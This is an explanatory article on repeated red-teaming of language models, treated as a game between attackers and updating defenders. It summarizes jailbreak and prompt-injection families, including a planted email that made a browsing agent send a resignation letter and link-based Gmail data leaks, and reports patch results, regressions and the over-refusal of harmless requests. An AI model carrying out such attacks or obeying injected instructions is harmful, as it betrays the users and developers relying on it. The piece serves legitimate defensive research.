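# Continuous red-teaming against defenders who update: attack selection, patch timing and evaluation as a non-stationary game

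## The attack-and-patch loop as a game

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its failures before outsiders do. In artificial intelligence, the system is usually a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) together with the filters, tools and permissions around it. The red team may consist of people, other models trained to write attacks, or both. Most attacks are either jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak gets a model to give help that its developer has forbidden. A prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model reads for its user, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against that user's interests. Attacks that share one technique form an attack family. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach their goal within a stated budget.

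Red teaming is usually repeated. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's account of its own practice, recommends break-fix cycles, which are repeated rounds of red teaming and mitigation until the system withstands a wide range of attacks. It also warns that a mitigation may introduce new risks. Repetition complicates measurement, because a success rate of 60% describes one attack against one version of a system, and the red team reports it hoping that the owner will replace that version. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2026) describes the usual result as a cat-and-mouse game in which attackers overfit to obsolete exploits and defenders lag behind new ones. The choices attackers and defenders make can be studied with bandit theory, which covers repeated choice among options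 with unknown rewards, and game theory, which covers choice against someone who is also choosing.

### One turn of the loop

A cycle begins when the red team probes the system. A judge, human or automatic, decides which attempts succeeded, and the team reports the successful ones. The defender then makes a patch, which can be a new filter rule, a retrained classifier, a retrained model or a restriction on what the system may do. The defender releases the patched system, and the team probes it again.

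OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a real case in which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, began attacking the safeguards that keep OpenAI's products from assisting biological misuse in May 2025. The institute probed prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute tested again, with meetings roughly every week. UK AISI produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering fixes, others to changes in policy enforcement or further classifier training. CAISI, a US government counterpart, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The CAISI team at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a hijacking of the agent itself to build a complete exploit that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed it within one business day of the report, so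 the 50% success rate was soon out of date.

Judging errors do more damage in a loop than in a single test. In *RedTWIZ*, Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025) built an automated red team for the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, where some teams attack coding assistants that other teams defend. One judge they tested caught 98.8% of the malicious code in their test set, but only 62.5% of the code it flagged was malicious. Another caught 75%, and 88.2% of what it flagged was malicious. They chose the second judge because false alarms would have directed later attacks at weaknesses that did not exist.

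Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, put the loop into mathematics. They start from a finite set of N attacks, some of which the current defence covers, and make three assumptions:

- Discovery: in every round, each uncovered attack has at least a probability ε of being found.
- Effective repair: the defender fixes whatever the team finds by the next round.
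- Retention: later updates never undo earlier protection.

If T is the round in which no uncovered attack remains, then the probability that T exceeds t is at most N(1 − ε)^t, and the expected value of T is at most N/ε. The loop therefore finishes, but it can take very many rounds when ε is small.

The number of rounds needed to patch every attack depends heavily on how much each patch covers. Suppose 100 open attacks fall into four families of 25, and each round tests one of the 100 at random. If a patch stops only the reported attack, finding the next unpatched attack takes an expected 100/k rounds when k remain. Summing over k from 100 down to 1 gives about 519 rounds to patch them all. If each patch instead stops the reported attack's whole family, the same calculation over four families gives about 8 rounds.

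Retention is probably the hardest of these assumptions to meet in practice. Majumdar and Chavan cite evidence that further training can disrupt a model's safety behaviour. The set of attacks also grows as models accept longer inputs and gain new tools. On an infinite attack surface, their theorem still implies that the defence will eventually cover each attack, but there may always be some attack it has not yet covered.

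### A running example

Consider a red team with 100 probes a week and four attack families. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Family | Success rate in week 1 | Rate after a patch | Effect of the model release in week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.06 | none |
| B | 0.40 | 0.04 | none |
| C | 0.30 | 0.03 | none |
| D | 0.10 | 0.01 | rises to 0.50 |

A patch cuts a family's rate to a tenth of what it was. The release in week 6 follows the defender's product schedule and does not depend on the red team. The team knows none of these numbers in advance and can learn about a family only by using probes on it.

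### What each side controls, sees and wants

The red team controls which families it probes, how many probes each gets, and what it reports. It sees the outcomes of its own attempts. The defender controls patches and releases, and sees the reports along with whatever the system logs.

The system's owner decides how much more a red team sees than an outside attacker. UK AISI worked with versions of the models that lacked some guardrails, read the reasoning of OpenAI's internal safety monitors, and worked with automatic account bans switched off. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) notes that the automated attacker OpenAI trains for its Atlas browser gets reasoning traces that the company withholds from outside users. Outside attackers have none of this access. By the end of the UK AISI work, developing an attack that got past the whole moderation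 system set off so many flags that an ordinary account would probably have been banned before the attack was finished. A red team's success rate therefore doesn't reliably show, when taken directly, how often an outsider would succeed.

Some owners restrict their red team to make it more like a real adversary. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker model at OpenAI that may alter only a single tool response or a small set of unprivileged files, which is roughly what a real adversary might control. An attack that breaks these rules earns zero reward, even if it works.

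The larger difference between the two kinds of attacker is in their goals. An outsider wants the stolen data or the forbidden instructions, so one working attack is enough, and it is most valuable while the defender does not know about it. A red team wants information and fixes, neither of which requires many successful attacks. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, UK AISI says its work is meant to equip governments with an understanding of AI's risks and help developers strengthen their systems.

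In the running example, a team that uses all 100 probes on family A can expect 60 successes, but the defender learns the same thing from all 60. A team that gives each family 25 probes can expect only 35 successes but will probably have a better report. The team has about a 93% chance of seeing every family work at least once, since 25 attempts at a success rate of 0.10 all fail only 7% of the time.

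*Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012) formalizes this aim. The problem came from electricity grids, where operators have minutes to find as many dangerous contingencies as they can and cannot simulate them all. The score is the number of distinct dangerous items found, so finding the same item again adds nothing. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) builds a similar rule into an attack generator that assembles its instructions from a library of parts. The generator blocklists each combination that succeeds, so selection has to move to related combinations.

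Rewarding an attacker only for success can make its attacks less varied. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker model whose only reward was whether each attack worked, and measured how much its attacks on the same target behaviour differed from one another. After twelve training iterations against a defender that never changed, this variety had fallen to 0.496 of its starting value. Against a defender that received regular updates, it had fallen to 0.891, and it later fell further. Each condition had a single run, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The loss of variety makes sense because, in every update that Tava compared, the successful attacks were more alike than the attacks as a whole, and training on success leads the attacker to produce more attacks like them.

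The defender wants attacks to fail, but a system that refuses everything is useless, so Liu and colleagues penalise the defender in their training game for refusing harmless requests. Their game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. This assumption is convenient for training two models against each other, but it is a poor description of a red team and a defender who work for the same owner, since both benefit from a good report. It may also fail with hostile attackers. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) point out in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that a terrorist's payoff can depend on the cost of an attack or its propaganda value, factors that may matter little to the defender.

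### Why success rates change

Success rates can change because the team reported something. If the team reports family A and the defender patches it, A's success rate falls from 0.60 to 0.06, while those of B, C and D stay the same (assuming the patch is narrow). Bandit theorists call this rested change, meaning that an option's reward changes only when someone uses that option.

Rates can also change because the defender released a new model for reasons unrelated to the team's attacks. Family D rises to 0.50 in week 6 even if the team has never tried it. This is restless change, which happens whether or not anyone uses the option, and it can raise or lower a rate. CyberScoop reported on tests by SplxAI, a red-teaming company, in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was three times more likely than the previous model to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse. A team that had dismissed a family as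 harmless on the older model would have had good reason to test it again.

Finally, a defender may anticipate the team. If the defender notices that the team always starts the week with the attack family that worked best the week before, it can harden that family just before the test and neglect the others. Report-driven patches depend on the team's actions only through its findings, but an anticipating defender responds to the team's habits and can harden a family before the team has reported anything about it.

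These causes are hard to separate in data. Horal and colleagues recorded final success rates of 27.83%, 34.93% and 12.29% in three successive tournaments. Between the first and second, they increased the number of attack strategies from four to seven and added an automatic planner. Before the third, they refined their attacks again, and the defenders had also become more resilient. Defenders often refused harmless prompts, which might reflect crude anticipation or just strictness. The percentages alone do not show how much of the final drop came from patches against known attacks. The causes also overlap in practice. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI has used precursors of GPT-Red in training every production model since GPT-5.2, so a scheduled release can include responses to earlier red teaming.

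### Leaders and followers

In a Stackelberg game, one side, the leader, commits first, and the other, the follower, sees the commitment and responds. The follower's optimal reaction is called its best response, and a sensible leader anticipates it. Korzhyk and colleagues describe the standard use in physical security, where the defender leads. Police at Los Angeles airport commit to a randomised schedule of checkpoints and dog patrols, and the model assumes that an attacker watches before choosing a target. Korzhyk and colleagues doubt that attackers always watch, because surveillance takes resources and some measures are hard to observe.

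The attacker can lead instead of the defender. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the order of play depends on who updates faster. In their example, a spam filter that stays in place for months leads, because spammers study it and write emails that get past it. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead, because they have to choose emails that will still get through after the filter reacts. The same reasoning applies to red teaming. If a red team changes its attacks weekly, a defender who patches every quarter leads, and one who patches within a day of each report follows.

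Who moves first also depends on the time scale. Within a single exchange, the attacker writes a prompt and the model answers it, so *MAGIC* (2026) models red teaming with the attacker moving first. Across releases, the defender usually moves first by shipping a version, which the red team then attacks.

### Bandits and regret

The name "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. In a bandit problem, a gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts, plays one at a time, and sees only what that machine pays. The gambler has to balance exploitation (playing the machine that has done best so far) against exploration (trying others that might be better). For a red team, the machines, or arms, are attack families, and each play is a probe.

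Horal and colleagues used this framing for their planner. In a simulation, they rotated evenly through seven attack strategies for 200 conversations, then used different selection rules for the next 200. Against one commercial model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, continued rotation succeeded 29% of the time, while the three bandit rules succeeded between 57% and 70.5% of the time. Exploitation works better against a fixed target, but it can leave some strategies largely untested. Against a smaller model, a rule that usually repeated the best performer so far spent 147 of its 200 conversations on one strategy, and another rule never tried two of the seven. The team picked a third rule for the tournament, partly because it spread its attempts more evenly.

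The usual yardstick for a selection rule is regret, the reward it lost relative to some comparison. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, define it against the best fixed arm, the single option that would have earned most if played in every round. When rewards change, this can be an undemanding standard. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, compare instead with the best option in each round, which gives dynamic regret. With x(i, t) for the expected reward of option i in round t, the two benchmarks are:

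- Best fixed option: the maximum over i of Σ x(i, t)
- Best option in each round: Σ of the maximum over i of x(i, t)

Regret is the benchmark minus what the team's choices earned. The gap between the benchmarks can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Besbes and colleagues can guarantee good performance against the harder benchmark only by assuming a limit on the total change in the rates, which they call the variation budget. When the rates change, old results still reduce the noise in an estimate, but they may describe a system that no longer exists.

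Over ten weeks of the running example, if the defender's only patch is to A after week 1, always playing A would produce 114 expected successes, B 400, and C and D 300 each. B is the best fixed choice. The best choice in each week is A in week 1, B in weeks 2 to 5 and D from week 6, for a total of 470. A team that always played B would have zero regret by the fixed standard and a dynamic regret of 70.

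The 400, however, assumes that B would have stayed unpatched. The defender patched A because the team had reported A, and a team that played only B would have reported B. If the defender had then patched B after week 1, B would have produced 40 successes in the first week and 4 in each of the other nine, for a total of 76. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi raise the same problem with a rigged casino, whose owner watches the gambler and sets the payouts accordingly. Ordinary regret evaluates a different way of playing using the payouts that actually occurred, whereas policy regret uses the payouts that the different way of playing would have led to.

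## What a patch does to an attack's success rate

In the running example, every patch cuts one family's success rate to a tenth and doesn't affect the others. Real patches vary more. Some stop only the reported attack, while others weaken several families. Shipping a patch can take less than a day or several weeks, and most patches risk blocking harmless users. These differences depend largely on which part of the system the defender changes.

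### Rules and classifiers in Rapid Response

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, built the first benchmark of the patching step. The models they tested are now old, so the absolute numbers are history, but the comparison between patching methods is still useful. Each of three target models (GPT-4o and two small open models) sat behind an input guard, a classifier that reads a request before the model does. The defender saw a few successful attacks from each of six strategies, including ciphers, gradual escalation over a conversation and repeated rewriting by an attacking model. It then responded with one of five methods:

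- Regex: a language model writes text-matching patterns that block the attacks.
- Guard fine-tuning: the defender retrains the guard on attacks and harmless requests.
- Embedding: a simple classifier sorts requests by a numerical summary of their content.
- Guard few-shot: the guard sees the five most similar known attacks next to each new request.
- Defence prompt: the system adds a short reminder of the model's principles to the user's request.

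A few examples aren't enough to train on, so all five methods also used generated attacks. For each strategy, a language model made 1,000 attempts to write new attacks in the style of an observed one, aimed at other harmful requests.

Guard fine-tuning worked best. After one example per strategy, it cut the success rate more than 240-fold on new attacks that used the same strategy, and more than 15-fold on variants that the defender had never seen. These are average reductions of 99.6% and 93.6%. An attack family that started at a 60% success rate would fall to about 0.25% and 4% respectively, and an attacker with a few dozen attempts would notice the difference.

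The gap probably exists because the look-alikes imitate the observed attack, including features that an attacker can change without giving up the strategy. The unseen variants used a different cipher, for example, or misspelled sensitive words. The regex results fit this explanation, since regex matches text. It cut success more than 15-fold on familiar attacks after a single example, but it lost much more of its effect on variants than guard fine-tuning did. Without look-alikes, guard fine-tuning left an average success rate of 12% across familiar attacks and variants together, compared with about 1.3% with the full 1,000 attempts per strategy.

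All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests, and guard fine-tuning added the fewest refusals. The test makes guard fine-tuning look somewhat better than it is. Peng and colleagues set the retrained guard's threshold to keep the refusal rate where it had been, and they drew the harmless test requests from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations as the harmless training examples. That collection also excludes queries that moderation tools had marked as inappropriate, so the test provides little evidence about borderline requests, such as a safety question about a dangerous chemical, which a patched guard seems most likely to block by mistake.

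The benchmark also stops after one patch. Its variants simulate an adaptive attacker, but they come from a fixed list, and nobody searched for new weaknesses in the retrained guard. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who learn which method a defender uses may be able to design attacks that evade it.

### Retraining a classifier in production

A rule needs no training run, so it can ship as soon as someone has checked it against harmless requests. Classifiers take longer to update, but perhaps only a little longer. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated update system at Sangfor, a Chinese technology company whose guardrail screens traffic for other companies' chatbots. Once staff confirm a new threat, language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples, other checks remove bad ones, and the system retrains the guardrail.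 A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. Sangfor's staff needed 40 to 90 hours per threat by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples are weak in such languages too.

Updating the main model this often would be much harder. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) notes that retraining a frontier model is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. On jailbreaks that people shared online in 2023, the miss rate of a classifier that was never updated rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months. Weekly retraining on the classifier's own predictions, with no new human labels, reduced misses from 4% to 0.3% while flagging 0.1% of harmless requests. However, the paper assumes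 that attackers do not try to evade the classifier. Its result concerns gradual drift in what people send, and self-labelling fails when a completely new kind of attack appears.

The Sangfor data also show that a patch can help legitimate users. Before the gambling update, the guardrail caught 42.6% of harmful gambling requests and wrongly blocked 17.8% of harmless ones. Afterwards it caught 98.9% and wrongly blocked 1.5%. Before the role-play update, the guardrail already caught 97.4% of harmful role-play requests, but only because it blocked most role-play requests, including 66.9% of the harmless ones. The update cut wrongful blocks to 1.7% and left detection almost unchanged at 97.7%, so a red team that measured only attack success would have seen almost no effect.

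Ming and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the choice of training examples. Their system keeps every example that the current guardrail misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, then adds easy examples, mainly from the class (harmful or harmless) that the guardrail already handles well. When they reversed this balance for gambling, the guardrail wrongly blocked 8.0% of harmless requests instead of 1.5%.

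### Updated classifiers that attackers broke again

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have a longer public record of patches and new successful attacks. They are filters trained on synthetic examples based on a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two families of attacks that got past an earlier generation. One split a harmful request into pieces and scattered them through harmless material. The other made the model disguise its answer, so that a filter reading only the answer did not flag it.

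Anthropic responded by changing the classifier to evaluate each answer together with the request that produced it, which should help against any disguise that makes sense only in context. Rapid Response instead trained the guard on more examples, but the guard still evaluated only the request.

Human red-teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the earlier system, or 0.0187 per thousand. Against the final redesign, they found one in 198,000, or 0.0051 per thousand. With counts this small, the improvement could be partly luck. At the old rate, 198,000 queries would produce about four vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Including the two intermediate versions gives better evidence, since the three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. The changes do not seem to have burdened users, since the refusal rate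 on production traffic was 0.073% for the earlier system and 0.050% for the final one. Reading whole exchanges initially raised compute use by half, but a lightweight first-stage check later reduced it to 3.5% of the earlier system's.

Even so, attackers kept finding ways through. Against one of the intermediate versions, participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found no single jailbreak that drew answers to all the target questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would give, but outside experts did find universal jailbreaks (techniques that work on most forbidden questions in a field), using automated tools and a lot of effort. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) then presented the first fully automated attack to produce universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their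 Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's latest deployed classifier. Many almost never got through, but some still did, and one automated attack evaded it 92–100% of the time. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance.

An updated classifier can drive the success rates of known attack families close to zero while a new family starts near 100%. An average over the known families would not include the new family's success rate.

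### Retraining the model: the Atlas loop

Adversarial training changes the model itself, by training it on attacks that currently fool it. OpenAI described such a loop in December 2025 for ChatGPT Atlas, whose agent reads web pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. The loop has roughly four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a language model to write prompt injections by reinforcement learning, which rewards it when an attack works.
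2. While planning an attack, this attacker can send a draft to a simulator. The simulator runs the Atlas agent on the draft and returns a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker revises the draft and tries again, several times if necessary, before committing to a final version.
4. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent against the best attacks, with priority for those that still succeed.

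The attacker learns much more from the trace than from a pass or fail result. If the agent noticed the injection, its reasoning may show what gave the attack away. OpenAI says the attacker found strategies that neither its human red team nor outside researchers had reported. In one demonstration, a planted email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

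OpenAI released a retrained agent to all Atlas users. It also used the traces to look for fixes outside the model, in monitoring, the safety instructions that the agent reads and other safeguards. But it did not publish success rates from before and after the update, whether the agent became worse at ordinary tasks, or how much time passed between discovery and release. Tech Digest's *OpenAI warns prompt injection attacks remain persistent risk for AI browsers* reports that a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections. The loop may well work, but outsiders cannot tell how far the success rate of any attack family fell.

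Retraining the model could in principle block more kinds of attack than a filter, because the model may learn to ignore hostile instructions in general. The side effects could be just as broad. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of security flaws in AI-written code, cites evidence that safety training can make a model more resistant to jailbreaks but less robust on classification tasks.

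### Restricting what the system can do

Some researchers doubt that better training will be enough for agents like Atlas. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security says that red teaming catches obvious failures but doesn't change the underlying problem. Eriksen calls for clearer boundaries on what these systems may do and whose instructions they should follow.

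Restricting what the agent can do provides such a boundary. Atlas has a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without access to the user's accounts, and it asks for confirmation before actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. An agent that cannot open the user's email cannot send a resignation letter from it, however cleverly an attacker words the injection, but it also cannot write the out-of-office reply. Confirmation limits the user less, but it protects only people who read what they are confirming.

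Narrow restrictions reduce an agent's usefulness even less, but they can fail in the same way as narrow filter rules. In June 2025, the security company Radware reported ShadowLeak, a flaw that let attackers extract Gmail data through ChatGPT's research agent. OpenAI patched it about six or seven weeks later, in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). ChatGPT also began to refuse one way of building web links that could carry stolen data. As eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* explains, Radware then found a variant, ZombieAgent, that leaked data through links the rule still allowed. OpenAI patched the variant in December, according to the OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026). Banning the agent from opening any link would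 have stopped both attacks but made it useless for much of its work.

Restrictions have no typical shipping time. ShadowLeak took weeks, whereas OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent exploit that CAISI reported within one business day.

### Spillover to other families

A patch aimed at one family can change the success rates of others. If the defender patches family j, the effect on any family i can be written as:

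x(i, after) = (1 − s(i, j)) × x(i, before)

Here x is the success rate and s(i, j) is the share of family i's success that the patch removes. In the running example, s is 0.9 for the patched family and 0 for the rest. The best method in Rapid Response achieved an s of about 0.996 for the observed strategy and 0.936 for its variants.

Spillover between more distant families appears weaker. Ming and colleagues tested each Sangfor version on threats it had not yet trained on. They report F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both missed attacks and wrongful blocks, so it is not a success rate. For attacks that disguise requests in mathematical notation, the score rose from 58.0 to 68.7 over five updates aimed at other threats, then to 97.0 in the one update aimed at these attacks.

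Spillover can also be negative, when a patch makes another family harder to catch. The update on territorial misinformation lowered the score on a published set of mathematical attacks from 78.2 to 70.8. In the role-play round, an extra corrective stage raised the score on every threat the guardrail had already learned but lowered the score on mathematical disguises from 73.2 to 68.7. Sangfor releases an update only if no earlier threat's score has dropped by more than 5 points. That rule protects old fixes, but it cannot prevent a drop on a family the company has not yet identified.

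Even moderate spillover can change which attack a red team should prefer. Suppose the patch to family A also cuts B's success rate by 30%, from 0.40 to 0.28. C, at 0.30, is now the best family, although the team has reported neither B nor C. A team relying on old results for B would still choose B. B's rate fell without anyone using B, so the change is not strictly rested.

### When a new release undoes a fix

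Later releases can raise a success rate again. If a release undoes a share r of an earlier patch, the new rate is:

x(new) = x(patched) + r × (x(original) − x(patched))

With r at 0.5, family A would rise from 0.06 to 0.33 in week 6 of the running example.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) measured a rise of this kind across three Anthropic models. Franco ran two attack families, tree search and persuasion, on the same 7,826 harmful requests against each model. Tree search tries many versions of an attack and revises them using the target's replies, while persuasion rewrites the request once, without feedback. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

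| Model, oldest first | Tree search | Persuasion | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.52% | 3.00% | 5.76% |
| Fable 5 | 5.02% | 0.42% | 2.72% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.75% | 7.63% | 8.19% |

Persuasion worked 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, though some of that increase may come from the newer attacking model Franco used against Fable 5.1. Tree search also succeeded more often on Fable 5.1, partly because Fable 5 replied to only 56% of the tree-search attempts, while Fable 5.1 replied to 76%. Among attempts that received a reply, the tree-search success rates were much closer, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1, but the persuasion gap did not shrink. The study cannot show that Fable 5.1 lost a particular fix, because Franco did not know what Anthropic had changed.

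Google's open Gemma models show a similar pattern over a longer period. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, ran a fresh automated search for attacks on each of four generations and found success rates of 21.3%, 19.0%, 33.7% and 12.3%. With three runs per model, these results are only suggestive, although every run on Gemma 3 had a higher rate than any run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. The changes also differed widely by type of harm. Between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, success on cybercrime requests fell from 83% to 2%, while success on misinformation requests fell only from 80% to 53%. Mitra suspects that adding image input disrupted Gemma 3's safety training, but cannot rule out other training changes or the model's greater capability.

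Increased capability plausibly explains some apparent regressions. *JailMeter* (2026), which tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 models, notes that smaller models sometimes resist complicated attacks only because they cannot follow the instructions. A more capable successor may follow them, so the success rate can rise even if the developer has not removed any protection.

Most of the evidence still points towards improvement. *JailMeter* found that attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, especially within a family of models. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) counted how many jailbreaks already known to the bug-bounty programme 0DIN worked on successive Anthropic models: 130 on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last count is a minimum, because 0DIN lost access to Fable 5 before it finished testing.

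However, counts of surviving attacks can miss a regression. When Mitra replayed attacks from other Gemma generations on Gemma 3, only 4.5–6.7% succeeded, compared with 33.7% for attacks developed against Gemma 3 itself. A defender who tested Gemma 3 only with saved attacks would have found it fairly safe, although it was the most vulnerable of the four models in Mitra's tests. Old attacks may also need only small changes to work again. *REPRO* (2026) describes attacks found on Grok-2 that often worked on later Grok versions with minimal adaptation, though it gives no measured rate.

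## Choosing attacks when success rates change by themselves

After a new release, a red team may have thousands of recorded attempts against the old version and must decide how far to trust them. Bandit theorists have worked out how much a team must lose when success rates keep changing, and which ways of handling old results keep that loss small. Their results assume restless change, meaning that the team's own attacks and reports don't affect the rates.

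### The variation budget

Besbes and colleagues measure the amount of change with the variation budget, V. Between each round and the next, take the option whose expected reward changes most and note the size of that change. V is an upper limit on the sum of these changes:

Σ over t of (maximum over i of |x(i, t + 1) − x(i, t)|) ≤ V

Here x(i, t) is the success rate of family i in round t, and each round is a single probe. Suppose we change the running example so that the defender doesn't fix A until the week 6 release. A then falls from 0.60 to 0.06 just as D rises from 0.10 to 0.50. Only the larger change counts, so V is 0.54. If the changes came a week apart, both would count and V would be 0.94. A slow decline in A of 0.001 per probe over 540 probes would also give a V of 0.54, so V does not distinguish sudden jumps from gradual drift.

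With K families and T probes, Besbes and colleagues prove that no selection rule can guarantee a dynamic regret below

C × (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

where C is a constant. Eight times as much variation doubles this bound. Eight times as many probes with the same variation make it four times as high, so the loss per probe halves.

The proof constructs a pattern of success rates that defeats every rule:

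1. Divide the T probes into blocks of length L. In each block, one family succeeds with probability 1/2 + ε and all the others with probability 1/2. A fresh random draw picks the better family for each block, so results from earlier blocks contain no information about the current one.
2. Telling a rate of 1/2 from a rate of 1/2 + ε takes about 1/ε² probes per family, or K/ε² in total. If ε is about √(K/L), the block ends before the team can reliably identify the better family.
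3. The team therefore loses roughly ε per probe, which comes to √(KL) per block. Over T/L blocks, it loses about T√(K/L).
4. Shorter blocks increase the loss, but every new block uses up ε of the variation budget. The shortest blocks the budget allows have length L = K^(1/3) × (T/V)^(2/3), and putting this into T√(K/L) gives (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

If every month brings as much change as the month before, V grows in proportion to T. The block length L then no longer depends on T, so a longer campaign contains more blocks of the same length. The team starts each block knowing nothing useful, and its loss per probe never shrinks. It may still find plenty of working attacks, but in the worst case its choices in the third year are no better than in the third month.

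The proof spreads the variation over many small changes that are hard to see through the noise. Real product releases are probably easier to handle, because they tend to bring a few large changes. Besbes and colleagues note that when the number of changes is limited and the rule can rely on that limit, regret can grow as slowly as √T.

But a team only gets this benefit if its rule allows for change. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, proved that any rule whose regret grows only logarithmically against a fixed target must have regret of at least order T/log T once the rates can jump. This is because such a rule keeps its regret low by probing weak-looking families only about log T times in the whole campaign, so the gaps between probes can be as long as T/log T. If a family improves during a gap, a team following the rule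 keeps using other families. Family D is an example. It looks poor for five weeks and is then the best choice for the rest of the campaign.

### Windows and discounts

The simplest remedy is a sliding window, which estimates every success rate from only the last τ probes. Garivier and Moulines combined it with an upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule. A UCB rule adds a margin to each family's average, with a wider margin for families that have fewer results, and picks the family with the highest total. When a family's results drop out of the window, its margin widens, so the team returns to families it had given up on.

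Discounting keeps every result but shrinks its weight by a constant factor, γ, each round. The rule also discounts the count of probes that determines the margin, as *Incentivized Exploration of Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2024) sets out. If weights halve every week and the team doesn't probe a family for three weeks, the family's count falls to an eighth of what it was and its margin becomes about 2.8 times as wide.

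Suppose the team in the altered example sends the same number of probes to every family each week. A's full average after week 6 is (5 × 0.60 + 0.06)/6 = 0.51. Leaving out random noise, the estimates for all four families are:

| Family | True rate in week 6 | Average of all six weeks | Weights halving weekly | One-week window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
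| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

In week 7, a team using the full average will pick A, which is now the worst family. The discounted estimates are highest for B, the second best, and the one-week estimates are highest for D, the best.

The one-week window does well here because the table leaves out noise. With 25 probes per family per week, it would rank C above B about 19% of the time, although B is the better family and neither has changed. The six-week average would do so only about 3% of the time. For A, the one-week estimate is better because the six-week average is off by 0.45, and their standard errors are similar, at about 0.05 and 0.04. A shorter window gives noisier estimates, but a longer one may include stale data. The best length depends on how often the rates change, which the team usually doesn't know.

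### Restarts and change detection

A scheduled restart throws away everything at fixed intervals. Besbes and colleagues analyse a version called Rexp3, which repeatedly runs and resets an older rule, Exp3. Exp3 gives every family a weight, all equal at first, and mostly picks families in proportion to their weights. After a success, it raises the weight of the family it used, and the increase is larger if that family had only a small chance of selection. A fixed share of the probes goes to families at random. Rexp3 resets all the weights after every batch of

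(K log K)^(1/3) × (T/V)^(2/3)

probes. For the altered example, with four families, 1,000 probes and V at 0.54, a batch is 267 probes long and about 11% of the probes are random. The second restart would come at probe 534, soon after the release at probe 500. The restarts at probes 267 and 801 would discard results that were still correct.

Rexp3's guaranteed regret matches the lower bound except for a factor that grows very slowly with the number of families. Besbes and colleagues simulated it on two options whose success rates rose and fell in opposite waves. With V fixed, regret grew roughly as T^0.70, close to the predicted power of 2/3. When V grew as T^0.9, regret grew roughly in proportion to T, so more experience brought almost no improvement.

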